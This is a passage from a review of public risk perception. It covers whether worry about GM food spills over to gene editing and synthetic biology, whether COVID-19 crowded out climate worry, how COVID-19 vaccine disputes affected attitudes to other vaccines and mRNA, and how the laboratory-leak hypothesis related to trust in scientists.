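The way researchers ask the question may also exaggerate the difference. Bearth and colleagues described GM and gene-edited tomatoes to 490 people in the UK and 505 in Switzerland, and participants in both countries accepted the edited ones more readily. But each participant judged both kinds, which draws attention to how they differ. A shopper who sees only the edited tomato might think of it as another GM food. Han and colleagues note that some Americans confuse the two, which could bias them against edited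 food. They also cite a study in which people familiar with GM food were more willing to eat gene-edited food. Familiarity with GM food may therefore raise acceptance of gene-edited food as well as lower it, although people who dislike GM food may have avoided learning about either.

To test directly whether similarity spreads worry, researchers could first measure people's opinions of GM food. They could then describe the same gene-edited tomato to some of them as a new kind of GM food and to others as the product of a faster form of traditional breeding. If similarity does spread worry, the earlier opinions should predict reactions to the tomato much better in the first group than in the second.

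An experiment by Vincenzina Caputo and colleagues, published in 2025 and described in the review, comes fairly close. It varied how shoppers were told that packaged lettuce was gene-edited. People would pay most for lettuce with a "bioengineered" label, more than for lettuce with a written description or a code to scan. The label did not lower the lettuce's value even though American law uses "bioengineered" for GM food, but shoppers may not have recognised the word as another name for GM. The experiment was also designed to compare kinds of label, and a label can differ from a code in convenience as well as in what it brings to mind.

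Other recent work deals mainly with benefits. *Psychosocial predictors and framing effects in the acceptance of new genomic techniques-treated cheese* (Castellini, Vezzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about health and sustainability in a representative Italian sample. The Center for Food Integrity's *Research Reveals What Drives Consumer Acceptance of Gene Editing in Food*, based on an American survey from August 2025, found that consumers were open to edited foods that offered better health, less waste or better animal welfare. The organisation has industry backing and promotes gene editing. Also, a food's benefits could persuade people to accept it whether or not they associate it with GM.

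### Synthetic biology and biological catastrophe

Synthetic biology, which designs and builds new biological systems, prompted the same predictions as nanotechnology. Marris (2015), in *The construction of imaginaries of the public as a threat to synthetic biology*, examined how its promoters came to see the public as a threat to it. If similarity to GM determined opinion, synthetic biology should have had a worse image than nanotechnology because, like GM, it involves engineering living things.

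*Image of Synthetic Biology and Nanotechnology* (Ineichen, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp, 2017) asked 1,474 students at two universities in Zurich to quickly choose words they associated with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and agricultural biotechnology. Nanotechnology had the most favourable associations and agricultural biotechnology the least, with synthetic biology in between. But when the students rated specific examples, they saw a high potential for harm in nanotechnology and found the benefits of synthetic biology particularly attractive. Most of them studied science or engineering, and fewer than one in ten of the students invited took part, so the wider Swiss public may think differently.

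*Cultural Cognition and Synthetic Biology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Mandel and Kahan, 2008) reports that, in an American survey of 1,500 people, hierarchical, conservative and highly religious people were the most concerned about synthetic biology. These people usually doubt warnings about environmental risks, including global warming. This pattern is harder to reconcile with spillover, because people who worried about the environment should have been the most concerned if that worry had spread to synthetic biology, or if a general fear of technology lay behind both. The researchers suggest instead that concern about synthetic biology can express a commitment to traditional authority.

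None of these surveys or experiments measured worry about a biological catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Their questions covered risk in general, labels or food that people might buy. According to Physics World, remarks by the Prince of Wales, now King Charles, led to headlines about an imagined nanotechnology catastrophe in which self-replicating nanorobots turn the planet into "grey goo". He later raised the possibility of a disaster like thalidomide, a concrete harm. Kahan and his colleagues did not include grey goo among the risks they described to their participants.

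The GM dispute also differs from the fallout scare and Fukushima because it did not begin with a disaster that clearly injured people or contaminated a place. If worry about GM food did spread to nanotechnology or gene editing, it spread from one disputed consumer risk to another, and most people could have avoided both by buying something else.

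## The COVID-19 pandemic and worry about climate change

The COVID-19 pandemic was the best natural test so far of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which holds that new worries displace old ones. It brought a large new worry within weeks, and researchers had already asked thousands of the people affected about climate change. Most surveys on GM food, by contrast, questioned people only once, about a dispute that had gone on for years. If the hypothesis is right, fear of the virus and of losing one's job should have reduced worry about the climate.

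### Recessions before the pandemic

The earlier evidence came mainly from recessions. Between April 2008 and October 2009, while the US economy shrank, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 44% to 35%. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) cites these polls and examines whether unemployment could explain such changes.

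They first compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes common to all states. When unemployment rose in a state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and the two effects were similar in size. In national surveys from October 2008 and the turn of 2010, as a state's unemployment rose, its residents became less likely to think that global warming was happening and less supportive of action against it. In California, rising unemployment in a county made its residents less likely to name the environment as the state's most important issue.

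Little of this evidence is about worry. Google searches measure attention, and the California question measures salience. One question in the national surveys asked how much the country should do about global warming and mentioned the economic costs. A person who has just lost a job may be less willing to pay those costs without being any less worried. The two national surveys also questioned different people.

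*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) notes that studies following the same individuals have typically found no effect. In a panel of 1,043 Americans questioned in 2008 and 2011, there was little sign that people whose finances or local economy had worsened were more likely to stop believing in climate change. Changing signals from politicians fitted the decline in belief better. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) describes research on another American panel that may reconcile the findings, because economic conditions mattered only for people in the labour force. These people had the most reason to worry about the economy, which is consistent with a finite pool of worry, but they also had the most to lose if climate policy eliminated jobs, so self-interest could explain the result equally well.

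The pandemic was a cleaner test in some respects. It arrived suddenly, and climate policy had not caused it, whereas people can blame climate policy for job losses in coal or oil. But the pandemic affected everyone, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and it also caused a recession.

### Climate worry before and during the pandemic

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered the same questions again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not detectably change. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans grew very slightly.

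The survey also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change.

These answers may not capture worry as a feeling, since a person can consider a problem serious without feeling anxious about it. Evensen and colleagues recommend more emotional measures. Events between the two surveys could also have made people more worried about the climate, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia. The pandemic could have reduced worry about climate change while these events increased it. This is less likely because Evensen and colleagues found that views changed similarly among people who had heard about the events and those who had not.

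*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 7,998 members of a Norwegian national panel, who rated their worry about climate change from 1 to 5 in January 2020 and January 2021. Their average worry fell slightly but significantly. Among everyone who answered in either year, it fell from 3.48 to 3.39. The fall was clear among people born before 1980 but not among younger people.

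This looks like weak support for the finite pool of worry, but Gregersen and colleagues also checked whether COVID-19 was responsible. If it was, the people most worried about infection should have had the largest drop in climate worry. In January 2021, 2,065 panel members rated their worry about catching the virus and about a family member catching it. Neither rating was significantly related to the change in climate worry. The correlation was 0.03 for worry about family members, and with a sample this large, the true correlation is very unlikely to be stronger than 0.07.

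Something else may therefore have caused the fall. Australia's bushfires were major news in January 2020, so climate worry may have been unusually high in the first survey, just as news stories may have inflated some Japanese worries before the Fukushima accident. The test was also limited because Norway had few COVID-19 deaths and its people were not very worried about catching the virus themselves. The infection questions also left out worries about jobs, loneliness or the economy, any of which might have displaced climate worry.

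A German study covered a much shorter period. On 18 March 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel said in a televised address that the country faced its greatest challenge since the Second World War. *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) compared people whom the German Socio-Economic Panel happened to interview in the 20 days before the address with those it interviewed in the 20 days after. The main comparisons covered about 7,700 people. No major climate protests or wildfires occurred during that time to confuse the comparison, and the researchers found no similar jump around the same date in 2018.

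After the address, people's worry about their finances was higher by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers normally vary). Their concern about the impacts of climate change was higher by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The transfer ratio from financial worry to climate worry is therefore 0.07 divided by 0.18, or about 0.4, though with the margin of error it could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.7. Even the lowest of these values would mean that financial worry did not crowd out climate worry. The increase in climate concern soon faded.

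Many Germans were already alarmed before Merkel spoke, so the comparison measures only the extra alarm that followed. Worry about one's own health rose by 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore a better test of whether financial worry displaces climate worry than of whether fear of illness does.

### Priorities and attention

Beiser-McGrath used a different British panel and reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion from Evensen and colleagues. The British Election Study surveyed its members in November 2019 and again in June 2020, the same month as Evensen and colleagues' second survey. People placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for the environment). The average moved 0.26 points towards growth. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about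 1 percentage point.

The two British studies are compatible because they measured different things. A person can give the economy higher priority during a lockdown and still think climate change is as serious as before. The changes in the table are also mostly small.

| Kind of measure | Question or data | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Climate change as a problem for one's family, 1 to 5 | UK | −0.10 |
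| Worry | Worry about climate change, 1 to 5 | Norway | −0.09 |
| Worry | Concern about the impacts of climate change | Germany | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Priority | Environment over economic growth, 0 to 10 | UK | −0.26 |
| Priority | Climate or environment as most important issue | UK | About −1 percentage point |
| Attention | Share of tweets containing "climate" | UK | −56% |

The British shift towards growth was 2.6% of the length of its scale, and the fall in perceived seriousness for one's family was 2.5% of the length of its scale. Evensen and colleagues report little evidence of a decline, while Beiser-McGrath reports a significant one, but much of the difference comes from how they describe their results.

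Attention changed far more. Evensen and colleagues counted words in almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. An increase in tweets about other subjects would also lower this share, but the total number of tweets would have had to more than double to explain the whole fall. Lockdown also stopped the mass protests that people had been tweeting about, so some of the decline may reflect fewer climate events rather than limited attention.

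Sisco and colleagues measured attention to climate change and worry about it in the United States, Italy and China, and found that attention fell during the pandemic while worry did not. An early account of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The surveys asked people how worried they were about various threats, and how much they had thought about and discussed them.

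As daily COVID-19 cases rose, survey respondents thought slightly less about climate change and worried slightly more about it. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* shows that even a hundredfold rise in cases was associated with changes of only a few hundredths of a point in their answers. The surveys are therefore good evidence against a large fall in worry, but only weak evidence that worry and attention moved in opposite directions.

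The supplement also shows that in weeks when COVID-19 got more attention on social media and in the news, climate change and terrorism got less. The economy and unemployment got more, evidently because a new threat draws attention to the problems it causes.

One later finding fits less well. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change contained fewer expressions of fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after allowing for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. People may have become less worried about the climate, or the most anxious users may have switched to tweeting about the virus, which would make the remaining climate tweets calmer even if nobody's worry had fallen. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly avoid this problem.

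### Why climate worry held up

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. During the 2008 recession it was a newer concern and easier to displace. Views tend to become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. The Norwegian results offer some support for this explanation, if younger people have grown up with climate change and hold firmer views on it.

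But climate worry could still rise. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) found that it increased strongly across 28 European countries between 2016 and 2021, with a slight increase between 2020 and 2021. Gregersen and colleagues note that worry reached a record high in several countries, including Norway, in the second half of 2021, while the pandemic was still going on.

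Other worries also held up, so the persistence of worry about climate change is hard to explain by anything special about that issue. In the six cities that Sisco and colleagues studied, worry about terrorism did not fall as COVID-19 cases rose. In Germany, concern about immigration, peace and social cohesion did not detectably change after Merkel's address. Berazneva and colleagues suggest that people may rank their worries, so that a shock displaces the less important ones first and spares climate change. The panel shows no sign of this among the worries it covered, though it could have missed small falls.

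People may instead have connected the two crises. According to *Credible Threat* (2020), people saw the pandemic and climate change as similar in many ways. Both are global, and scientists asked governments to act on both before the worst effects appeared. If similarity spreads worry, the pandemic could have both raised climate worry and competed with it, leaving little net change. Sisco and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking people how closely the two were related. Perceived similarity accounted for some, but not all, of the positive relationship between the two worries.

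Similarity also cannot easily explain why worry about terrorism stayed the same, unless people thought terrorism resembled the pandemic too. The simplest interpretation is that people's capacity for worry either is not fixed or is large enough that even a pandemic did not exhaust it.

### Do worried people worry about both?

Several researchers concluded that fear of COVID-19 increased climate worry. Stefkovics and colleagues found that Europeans who were more afraid of the virus were also more worried about climate change, and wrote that one fear "reinforces" the other. But a common cause could explain this. Gregersen and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to worry may be why worries about infection and climate change also went together in Norway. The correlation there was about 0.2, but worry about infection was unrelated to the change in climate worry. We would expect this pattern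 if a lasting trait caused both worries and neither affected the other.

American data suggest that the trait is more than anxiety. Sisco and colleagues surveyed 5,059 Americans in April 2020. The table, based on the supplement, shows how much more worried people were about four other subjects for each extra point of worry about COVID-19. The figures are adjusted for party, ideology, age, income and several other factors.

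| Subject | Extra worry per point of COVID-19 worry |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.49 |
| The economy | 0.17 |
| Immigration | 0.07 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.01 |

A general tendency to worry doesn't fit these results well, because it should put all four figures well above zero. Spillover between related hazards doesn't fit well either, because the pandemic was damaging the economy, yet worry about the economy had a much weaker link to COVID-19 than worry about the climate did. Trust in scientists is a more plausible explanation, since scientists were the main source of warnings about both the virus and the climate. Americans were also divided along party lines over both issues, and questions about party and ideology measure such differences only roughly.

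The findings on support for climate policies suggest the same conclusion. In the six-city surveys, people more worried about COVID-19 supported climate policies more in all three countries, but the link was over four times as strong in the United States as in China. There is no obvious reason why a psychological tendency for worry to spread would vary so much between countries, whereas the politics of the two issues did.

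A lasting trait cannot explain one of Sisco and colleagues' results: when the same person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. This is evidence against the finite pool of worry, but it does not prove spillover, because a bad mood, a frightening week of news or a different way of using the scale could raise both answers at once.

How personal the danger feels may also matter. Among 434 American adults surveyed online in February 2021, those who thought COVID-19 was a severe disease were more concerned about climate change, while those who thought they were likely to catch it were less concerned. Perhaps general alarm about the world spreads to other problems, while a threat to oneself reduces concern about them. But the survey was small and questioned people only once. Some people may have thought they were likely to catch the virus because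 they couldn't do their jobs from home, and people in such jobs may differ in their views on climate change for other reasons. In the larger Norwegian sample, people who worried about catching the virus themselves were slightly more worried about climate change.

### Why attention matters to governments

Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time, and public attention influences which ones they choose. In June 2020, climate change had slipped among the issues British voters named as most important, but their views of how serious it was had barely changed since the previous year. If governments are guided by which issue voters name as most important, they can set aside a problem that worries people as much as before.

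Attention matters less when the public votes on a question directly. Kahn and Kotchen mention a 2010 proposal in California to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell below 5.5%. Their findings suggested that a weak economy would help the proposal, but voters rejected it that November. However, few laws are put to a public vote.

Attention can also affect which policies people support. In an experiment from *Credible Threat*, described by Gregersen and colleagues, Americans tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, COVID-19 or climate change. The researchers took this as evidence of a finite pool of worry, but limited attention explains it equally well.

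One response is issue linkage, which joins the neglected problem to the one that has the public's attention. Beiser-McGrath recommends combining climate and economic policy, for example by returning carbon tax revenue to households. The reason is that during the pandemic, people who kept their jobs or found work shifted towards economic growth, while those who remained unemployed shifted towards the environment. The shift towards growth thus seems to have come from people with something to lose. Policies that protect incomes could reassure them, but would do little if the cause were an exhausted capacity for worry.

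The share of voters naming climate change as the most important issue fell more on the left, probably because more left-wing voters had named it before. Kahn and Kotchen found a similar pattern in the earlier recession, when searches for "global warming" fell most in states that leaned Democratic. An issue may therefore lose the most attention among its strongest supporters during a crisis, at least for a while, because they were the ones giving it attention.

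### War and rising prices

Researchers could test these ideas again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the rise in prices that followed. Sustainability Magazine's *Ipsos* (2025) reports polling in which climate change fell sharply in the public's ranking of concerns, behind war and the cost of living. A ranking is better evidence about priorities than about worry, though the magazine describes the fall as a decline in climate concern.

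Experiments on the pandemic and the war in Ukraine have given mixed results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes one in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read a message about the climate. This may not be crowding out, because the climate message could have raised support while the others had no effect. The paper also describes a German experiment in which the war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. In a British experiment, reminders of the threat from COVID-19 did not reduce environmentally friendly behaviour or intentions either.

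All these participants lived outside the war zone. Błaszczyk and Dyczek interviewed 2,014 Ukrainian adults by telephone in September and October 2023. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much the war had changed their lives, and asked how worried they were about experiencing bad weather related to climate change within three years. If an immediate danger crowds out worry about a more distant one, the people most affected by the war should have worried least about the weather.

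Instead, 56% of the people who said that their lives had changed completely were highly concerned about such weather, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little change. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the first group's odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of the second. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma destroys people's sense that the world is safe and makes other disasters easier to imagine. If so, a concrete harm could increase worry about a danger that people have not yet experienced.

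However, only people who gave the maximum answer of 10 were more concerned. Among those who answered from 6 to 9, 40% were highly concerned, no more than among those who answered from 0 to 5. Błaszczyk and Dyczek propose that only the most severe experiences have this effect. But some people tend to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question, and they are likely to answer both "completely" and "very worried". The survey can't separate the two explanations because it has no answers from before the invasion. It also can't show whether people were thinking of a changing climate or of environmental damage from the war, such as the flood after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed three months earlier.

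## COVID-19 vaccines, laboratory leaks and trust in biotechnology

The COVID-19 pandemic barely changed how worried people were about the climate, but it started long disputes over vaccines, a new way of making them, and research on dangerous viruses. In these disputes, many people came to fear the protective measure more than the disease. This counts as backlash only where the vaccination campaign, or the rules that came with it, turned people against measures they had previously accepted.

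### From one vaccine to others

The main American evidence comes from *COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes* (Lunz Trujillo, Green and colleagues, 2024). In each of a series of online surveys, the researchers asked roughly 20,000 adults whether vaccines are safe, whether they are well tested and whether their side effects outweigh their benefits. They then scored each person's general vaccine scepticism from 0 to 12. The average fell from 4.25 in December 2020 to 3.90 in February 2021, just after the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, and stayed close to 4 for the next year. Americans as a whole did not become more sceptical of vaccines over this period. Democrats became less sceptical, while Republicans changed little.

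The researchers looked at 397 people who had answered in both December 2020 and March 2022. Those who had been keen to get the COVID-19 vaccine became less sceptical of vaccines in general, relative to those who had not. The difference between the keenest and the least keen was 0.09, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point out of 12. Republicans became more sceptical relative to Democrats by a similar amount. The 0.09 figure relates people's starting view of one vaccine to their later change on others, so it is not a transfer ratio.

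In the same panel, people who were sceptical of vaccines in general in December 2020 later became less willing to get the COVID-19 vaccine, which is evidence that earlier distrust also shaped opinion of the new vaccine. This relationship was much stronger (−0.59), although it is based on only 202 people. General distrust of vaccines and opinion of the COVID-19 vaccine probably influenced each other, and the panel began too late to show how people felt before the pandemic.

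Between June 2021 and March 2022, scepticism rose both among Republicans who had received the COVID-19 vaccine and among those who had not. Some of this rise probably occurred because many reluctant people got vaccinated in those months, which can raise the average in both groups without anyone changing their mind. For example, suppose two vaccinated people score 2 and 4 for scepticism, and two unvaccinated people score 6 and 8. If the person who scores 6 then gets vaccinated, the vaccinated average rises from 3 to 4 and the unvaccinated average from 7 to 8.

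Lunz Trujillo and colleagues also asked about vaccines still in development. After controlling for politics, education and the belief that childhood vaccines cause autism, people who refused the COVID-19 vaccine were 41 percentage points more likely to say they would refuse a Lyme disease vaccine and 20 points more likely to say they would refuse a personalised cancer vaccine. The Lyme question dates from April 2020, eight months before Americans could get a COVID-19 vaccine, so respondents were rejecting a product that did not exist yet and could not have been reacting to the vaccination campaign. Their answers more likely reflect existing distrust that a single question about autism could not fully capture.

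In an interview with the radio station WBGO (2025), Matthew Motta, one of the researchers, traced the party divide over vaccines to President Donald Trump's efforts in 2020 to portray COVID-19 as not very serious. People who do not fear a disease have little reason to want a vaccine against it, and on this account their distrust of vaccines developed later.

### People who changed their minds

*Spillover effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Soveri, Karlsson and colleagues, 2023) uses two Finnish panels that began before the pandemic. One surveyed 205 adults in 2019 and again around the start of April 2020. The other surveyed 197 parents in 2018 and again in mid-2021. The table shows the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Values smaller than about 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

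| Attitude | Adults, 2019 to 2020 | Parents, 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccines are beneficial | +0.46 | +0.19 and +0.33 (two questions) |
| Influenza vaccines are safe | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Influenza is serious enough to vaccinate against | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Childhood vaccines are beneficial | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Childhood vaccines are safe | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Measles is serious | −0.03 | +0.07 |
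| Trust in health professionals | +0.31 | +0.08 |

The Finns surveyed came to view influenza vaccines more favourably, the opposite of a backlash. In the first panel this happened before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, so the cause must have been the disease itself or something else that happened that year. But the samples were small, and participants already tended to favour vaccines at the start. Only 4% of the adults originally invited to the first study completed both surveys, and people who resent health authorities are probably less likely to answer two questionnaires about vaccines.

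Official records avoid this problem because they include everyone. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on routine childhood vaccination uptake* (Pijpers, Haverkate and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1.38 million Dutch children to see whether each had received a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and polio by the age of six months. The share rose from 95% of children born in 2016 to 96% of those born in 2019, then fell to 93% for 2021 and 89% for 2024.

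Part of the fall is due to a change in how vaccinations are recorded. Since January 2022, Dutch parents have had to consent before a vaccination goes into the national register, and on average 1.7% do not. Correcting for this would raise the 2024 figure to about 91%, which still leaves a fall of about five percentage points.

Pijpers and colleagues also compared siblings, which helps to separate parents who changed their behaviour from those who had always refused. Of 326,981 families with at least two children, 92% had vaccinated all of them on time and 4% had vaccinated none. In the other 4%, the children differed. Within these families, after adjustment for birth order, the odds of vaccination for a child due for the vaccine after the pandemic were 0.15 times those for a sibling due before it. The ratio is this low because it leaves out the great majority of families, who treated all their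 children alike. Even so, lifelong distrust cannot explain why the same parents vaccinated one child and not the next.

It is not clear from the records why these parents changed. Uptake dropped by about one point as soon as the pandemic began, when lockdowns disrupted clinics and there was not yet a COVID-19 vaccine. The later decline fits a loss of confidence better, since it continued for years after the restrictions ended. But Dutch coverage had already been falling for several years before the pandemic. *COVID-19 and regional inequalities in childhood vaccination uptake in England* found that English uptake was also declining before the first lockdown, and that the odds of vaccination fell by a further 12 to 13% afterwards.

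Another survey covered only parents whose children had completed their routine vaccinations before the pandemic. *Parental hesitancy and refusal toward routine childhood vaccination* reports that 9.7% of them would refuse these vaccines if they were deciding today, and 23.4% were hesitant. Some of these parents may already have had doubts when they vaccinated their children, and no earlier survey exists for comparison.

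The timing of changes in US influenza vaccination suggests that the dispute over the COVID-19 vaccine influenced them. UCLA Health's *Factors causing low COVID-19 vaccination have spilled over* describes an analysis of state records in which influenza vaccination was fairly stable in the winter of 2020–21, when COVID-19 was spreading but few people could get vaccinated against it. The next winter, influenza vaccination fell from 43.7% to 39.2% in states with below-average COVID-19 vaccination and rose from 49.0% to 52.8% in the states with the highest. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to almost 14. If fear of infection had been the main influence, the gap should have opened a year earlier. State averages cannot show whether the people who skipped the influenza vaccine were the same people who had refused the COVID-19 vaccine.

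In *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*, Viskupič and Wiltse (2025) found no sign that mentioning the COVID-19 vaccine made people less willing to get the influenza vaccine. Their experiment included 591 registered voters in South Dakota. One group read nothing about vaccines, another read about the benefits of the influenza vaccine, and a third also read that people could get both vaccines at the same visit. Willingness to get the influenza vaccine averaged 3.6 out of 5 in both the first and third groups. Among Republicans, it averaged 3.1 in the first group and 3.3 in the third. But the experiment took place in April 2024, after three years of argument about COVID-19 vaccines. If that dispute had already changed people's view of influenza vaccines, one more mention would not change it again. The text also gave participants no reason to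 think worse of the COVID-19 vaccine, so it created no new distrust that could spread to the influenza vaccine.

### Opposition to compulsion

Much of the American reaction was about who should decide whether people get vaccinated, rather than whether vaccines are safe. CIDRAP's *Pandemic changed attitudes toward mandating childhood vaccinations* describes an analysis of 21 polls from before and after the pandemic. Parents' views on school vaccine requirements changed, but belief in the safety of childhood vaccines did not fall. Lunz Trujillo and colleagues expected arguments from general principles to spread more easily to other vaccines, because an argument about personal freedom applies to any compulsory vaccine, while an objection to hasty testing applies only to a new one. But their experiment gave inconsistent results, and reminding people of COVID-19 vaccine mandates raised support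 for requiring childhood vaccines in schools.

Legislators reacted more strongly than parents. According to CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests*, the number of vaccine bills in state legislatures rose from 386 in 2019 to 1,154 in 2021. Between 2019 and 2023, lawmakers introduced 1,513 bills to weaken vaccine requirements, funding or access. Republicans sponsored 86% of them. Only 138 of the 1,513 became law, compared with 377 bills that promoted vaccination. Sheridan (2026) reports in *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* that Florida's campaign to end school vaccine requirements had also stalled by June 2026.

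In August 2026 Trump signed an order that scaled back the childhood vaccine schedule. CLG News' *Trump vaccine order takes aim at states that limit exemptions* (2026), a repost of a Stateline report, says the order also threatens legal action against the four states that allow neither religious nor personal exemptions from school vaccine requirements.

### Opposition to mRNA

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 were the first widely used mRNA vaccines. They carry instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of the virus. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* notes that some people wrongly believe mRNA vaccines can alter their DNA. That fear is about the method, so it applies equally to later mRNA vaccines against any disease.

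Official opposition extended to other mRNA vaccines in 2025. In May the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*). On 5 August HHS (2025) announced that it would wind down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the agency that funds medical defences against pandemics and other emergencies. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists 22 affected projects, including another bird flu vaccine. HHS said mRNA vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. In Science News's *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*, scientists said the government's concerns about safety and efficacy were factually incorrect.

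These cuts are the clearest link in this case between a dispute over an existing vaccine and protection against a catastrophic risk. Bird flu does not spread easily between people, but a strain that did could cause a pandemic worse than COVID-19. However, a few officials made the decision, so it does not show what the public wanted.

The opposition also had limits. BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) reports that the decision did not affect HHS's other uses of mRNA. Early in 2026, according to Alvarado's *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to review Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine. Its advisory panel backed the vaccine unanimously in June, and the agency approved it in August. Experts quoted in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*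 cautioned that the approval did not mean the government had embraced the technology. Pecci's *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (2026) warned that public scepticism about mRNA could limit the vaccine's use.

Cancer research continued with far less trouble. Scientists presented more than 130 studies of mRNA cancer vaccines at a single conference in 2026, according to *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts* (Steenhuysen, 2026). In August, good results for a melanoma vaccine added $45 billion to Moderna's market value in one day (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026, *Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street’s faith in Moderna*).

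Many people seem to have extended their distrust of COVID-19 vaccines to vaccines as a group, rather than objecting mainly to mRNA. Refusing the COVID-19 vaccine was less strongly associated with refusing a future cancer vaccine, which the survey described as using mRNA, than with refusing a future Lyme vaccine, for which the question did not mention mRNA. This comparison is imperfect because the two surveys took place 17 months apart and people may accept more risk to avoid cancer. Influenza vaccination also fell in some states when nearly all influenza vaccines were conventional. By contrast, opponents of GM food objected to the method from the beginning.

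### The laboratory-leak hypothesis

According to the laboratory-leak hypothesis, the pandemic began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, rather than with a virus that passed naturally from animals to people. Scientists have not settled the question. Someone who believes in a leak has reason to fear that research could cause a worse pandemic, and to want limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They may also conclude that scientists hid the truth.

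Researchers have paid much more attention to the second reaction than to the first. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey in seven European countries, found that at least a third of respondents in each country believed that the virus had escaped or been released deliberately. The odds of trusting scientists were less than half as high among people who believed in a deliberate release as among those who did not (odds ratio 0.43).

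This comparison does not show that the belief reduced trust. People who thought that 5G phone signals made COVID-19 symptoms worse also had lower odds of trusting scientists (0.53), although that belief has nothing to do with laboratories. A general readiness to reject official accounts could explain both results. Alleging a deliberate release is also a much stronger accusation than alleging an accident, so the 0.43 figure may not apply to people who suspect an accidental leak.

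Scientists' response to the laboratory-leak hypothesis may have damaged public trust more than the hypothesis itself did. In February 2020 a letter in *The Lancet* dismissed talk of a laboratory origin as "conspiracy theories", and one of its organisers had worked closely with the Wuhan laboratory. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* argues that such premature dismissals helped to break public trust. If so, the loss of trust was a backlash against the scientists who made them. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of trust before and after the dismissals.

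An experiment on a different controversy shows that distrust can spread in this way. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that Trump supporters randomly chosen to learn of the endorsement trusted *Nature* less than those who were not. They also rated American scientists in general as less well informed and more biased, though this effect was considerably smaller than the effect on the journal.

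Trust in scientists held up in some places during the pandemic. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* found that 33% of 2,035 people said their trust had grown since the pandemic began and 7% said it had shrunk, though people's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable. In Germany, *An anchor in troubled times* found a large rise in trust in science by April 2020 and a smaller decline by November.

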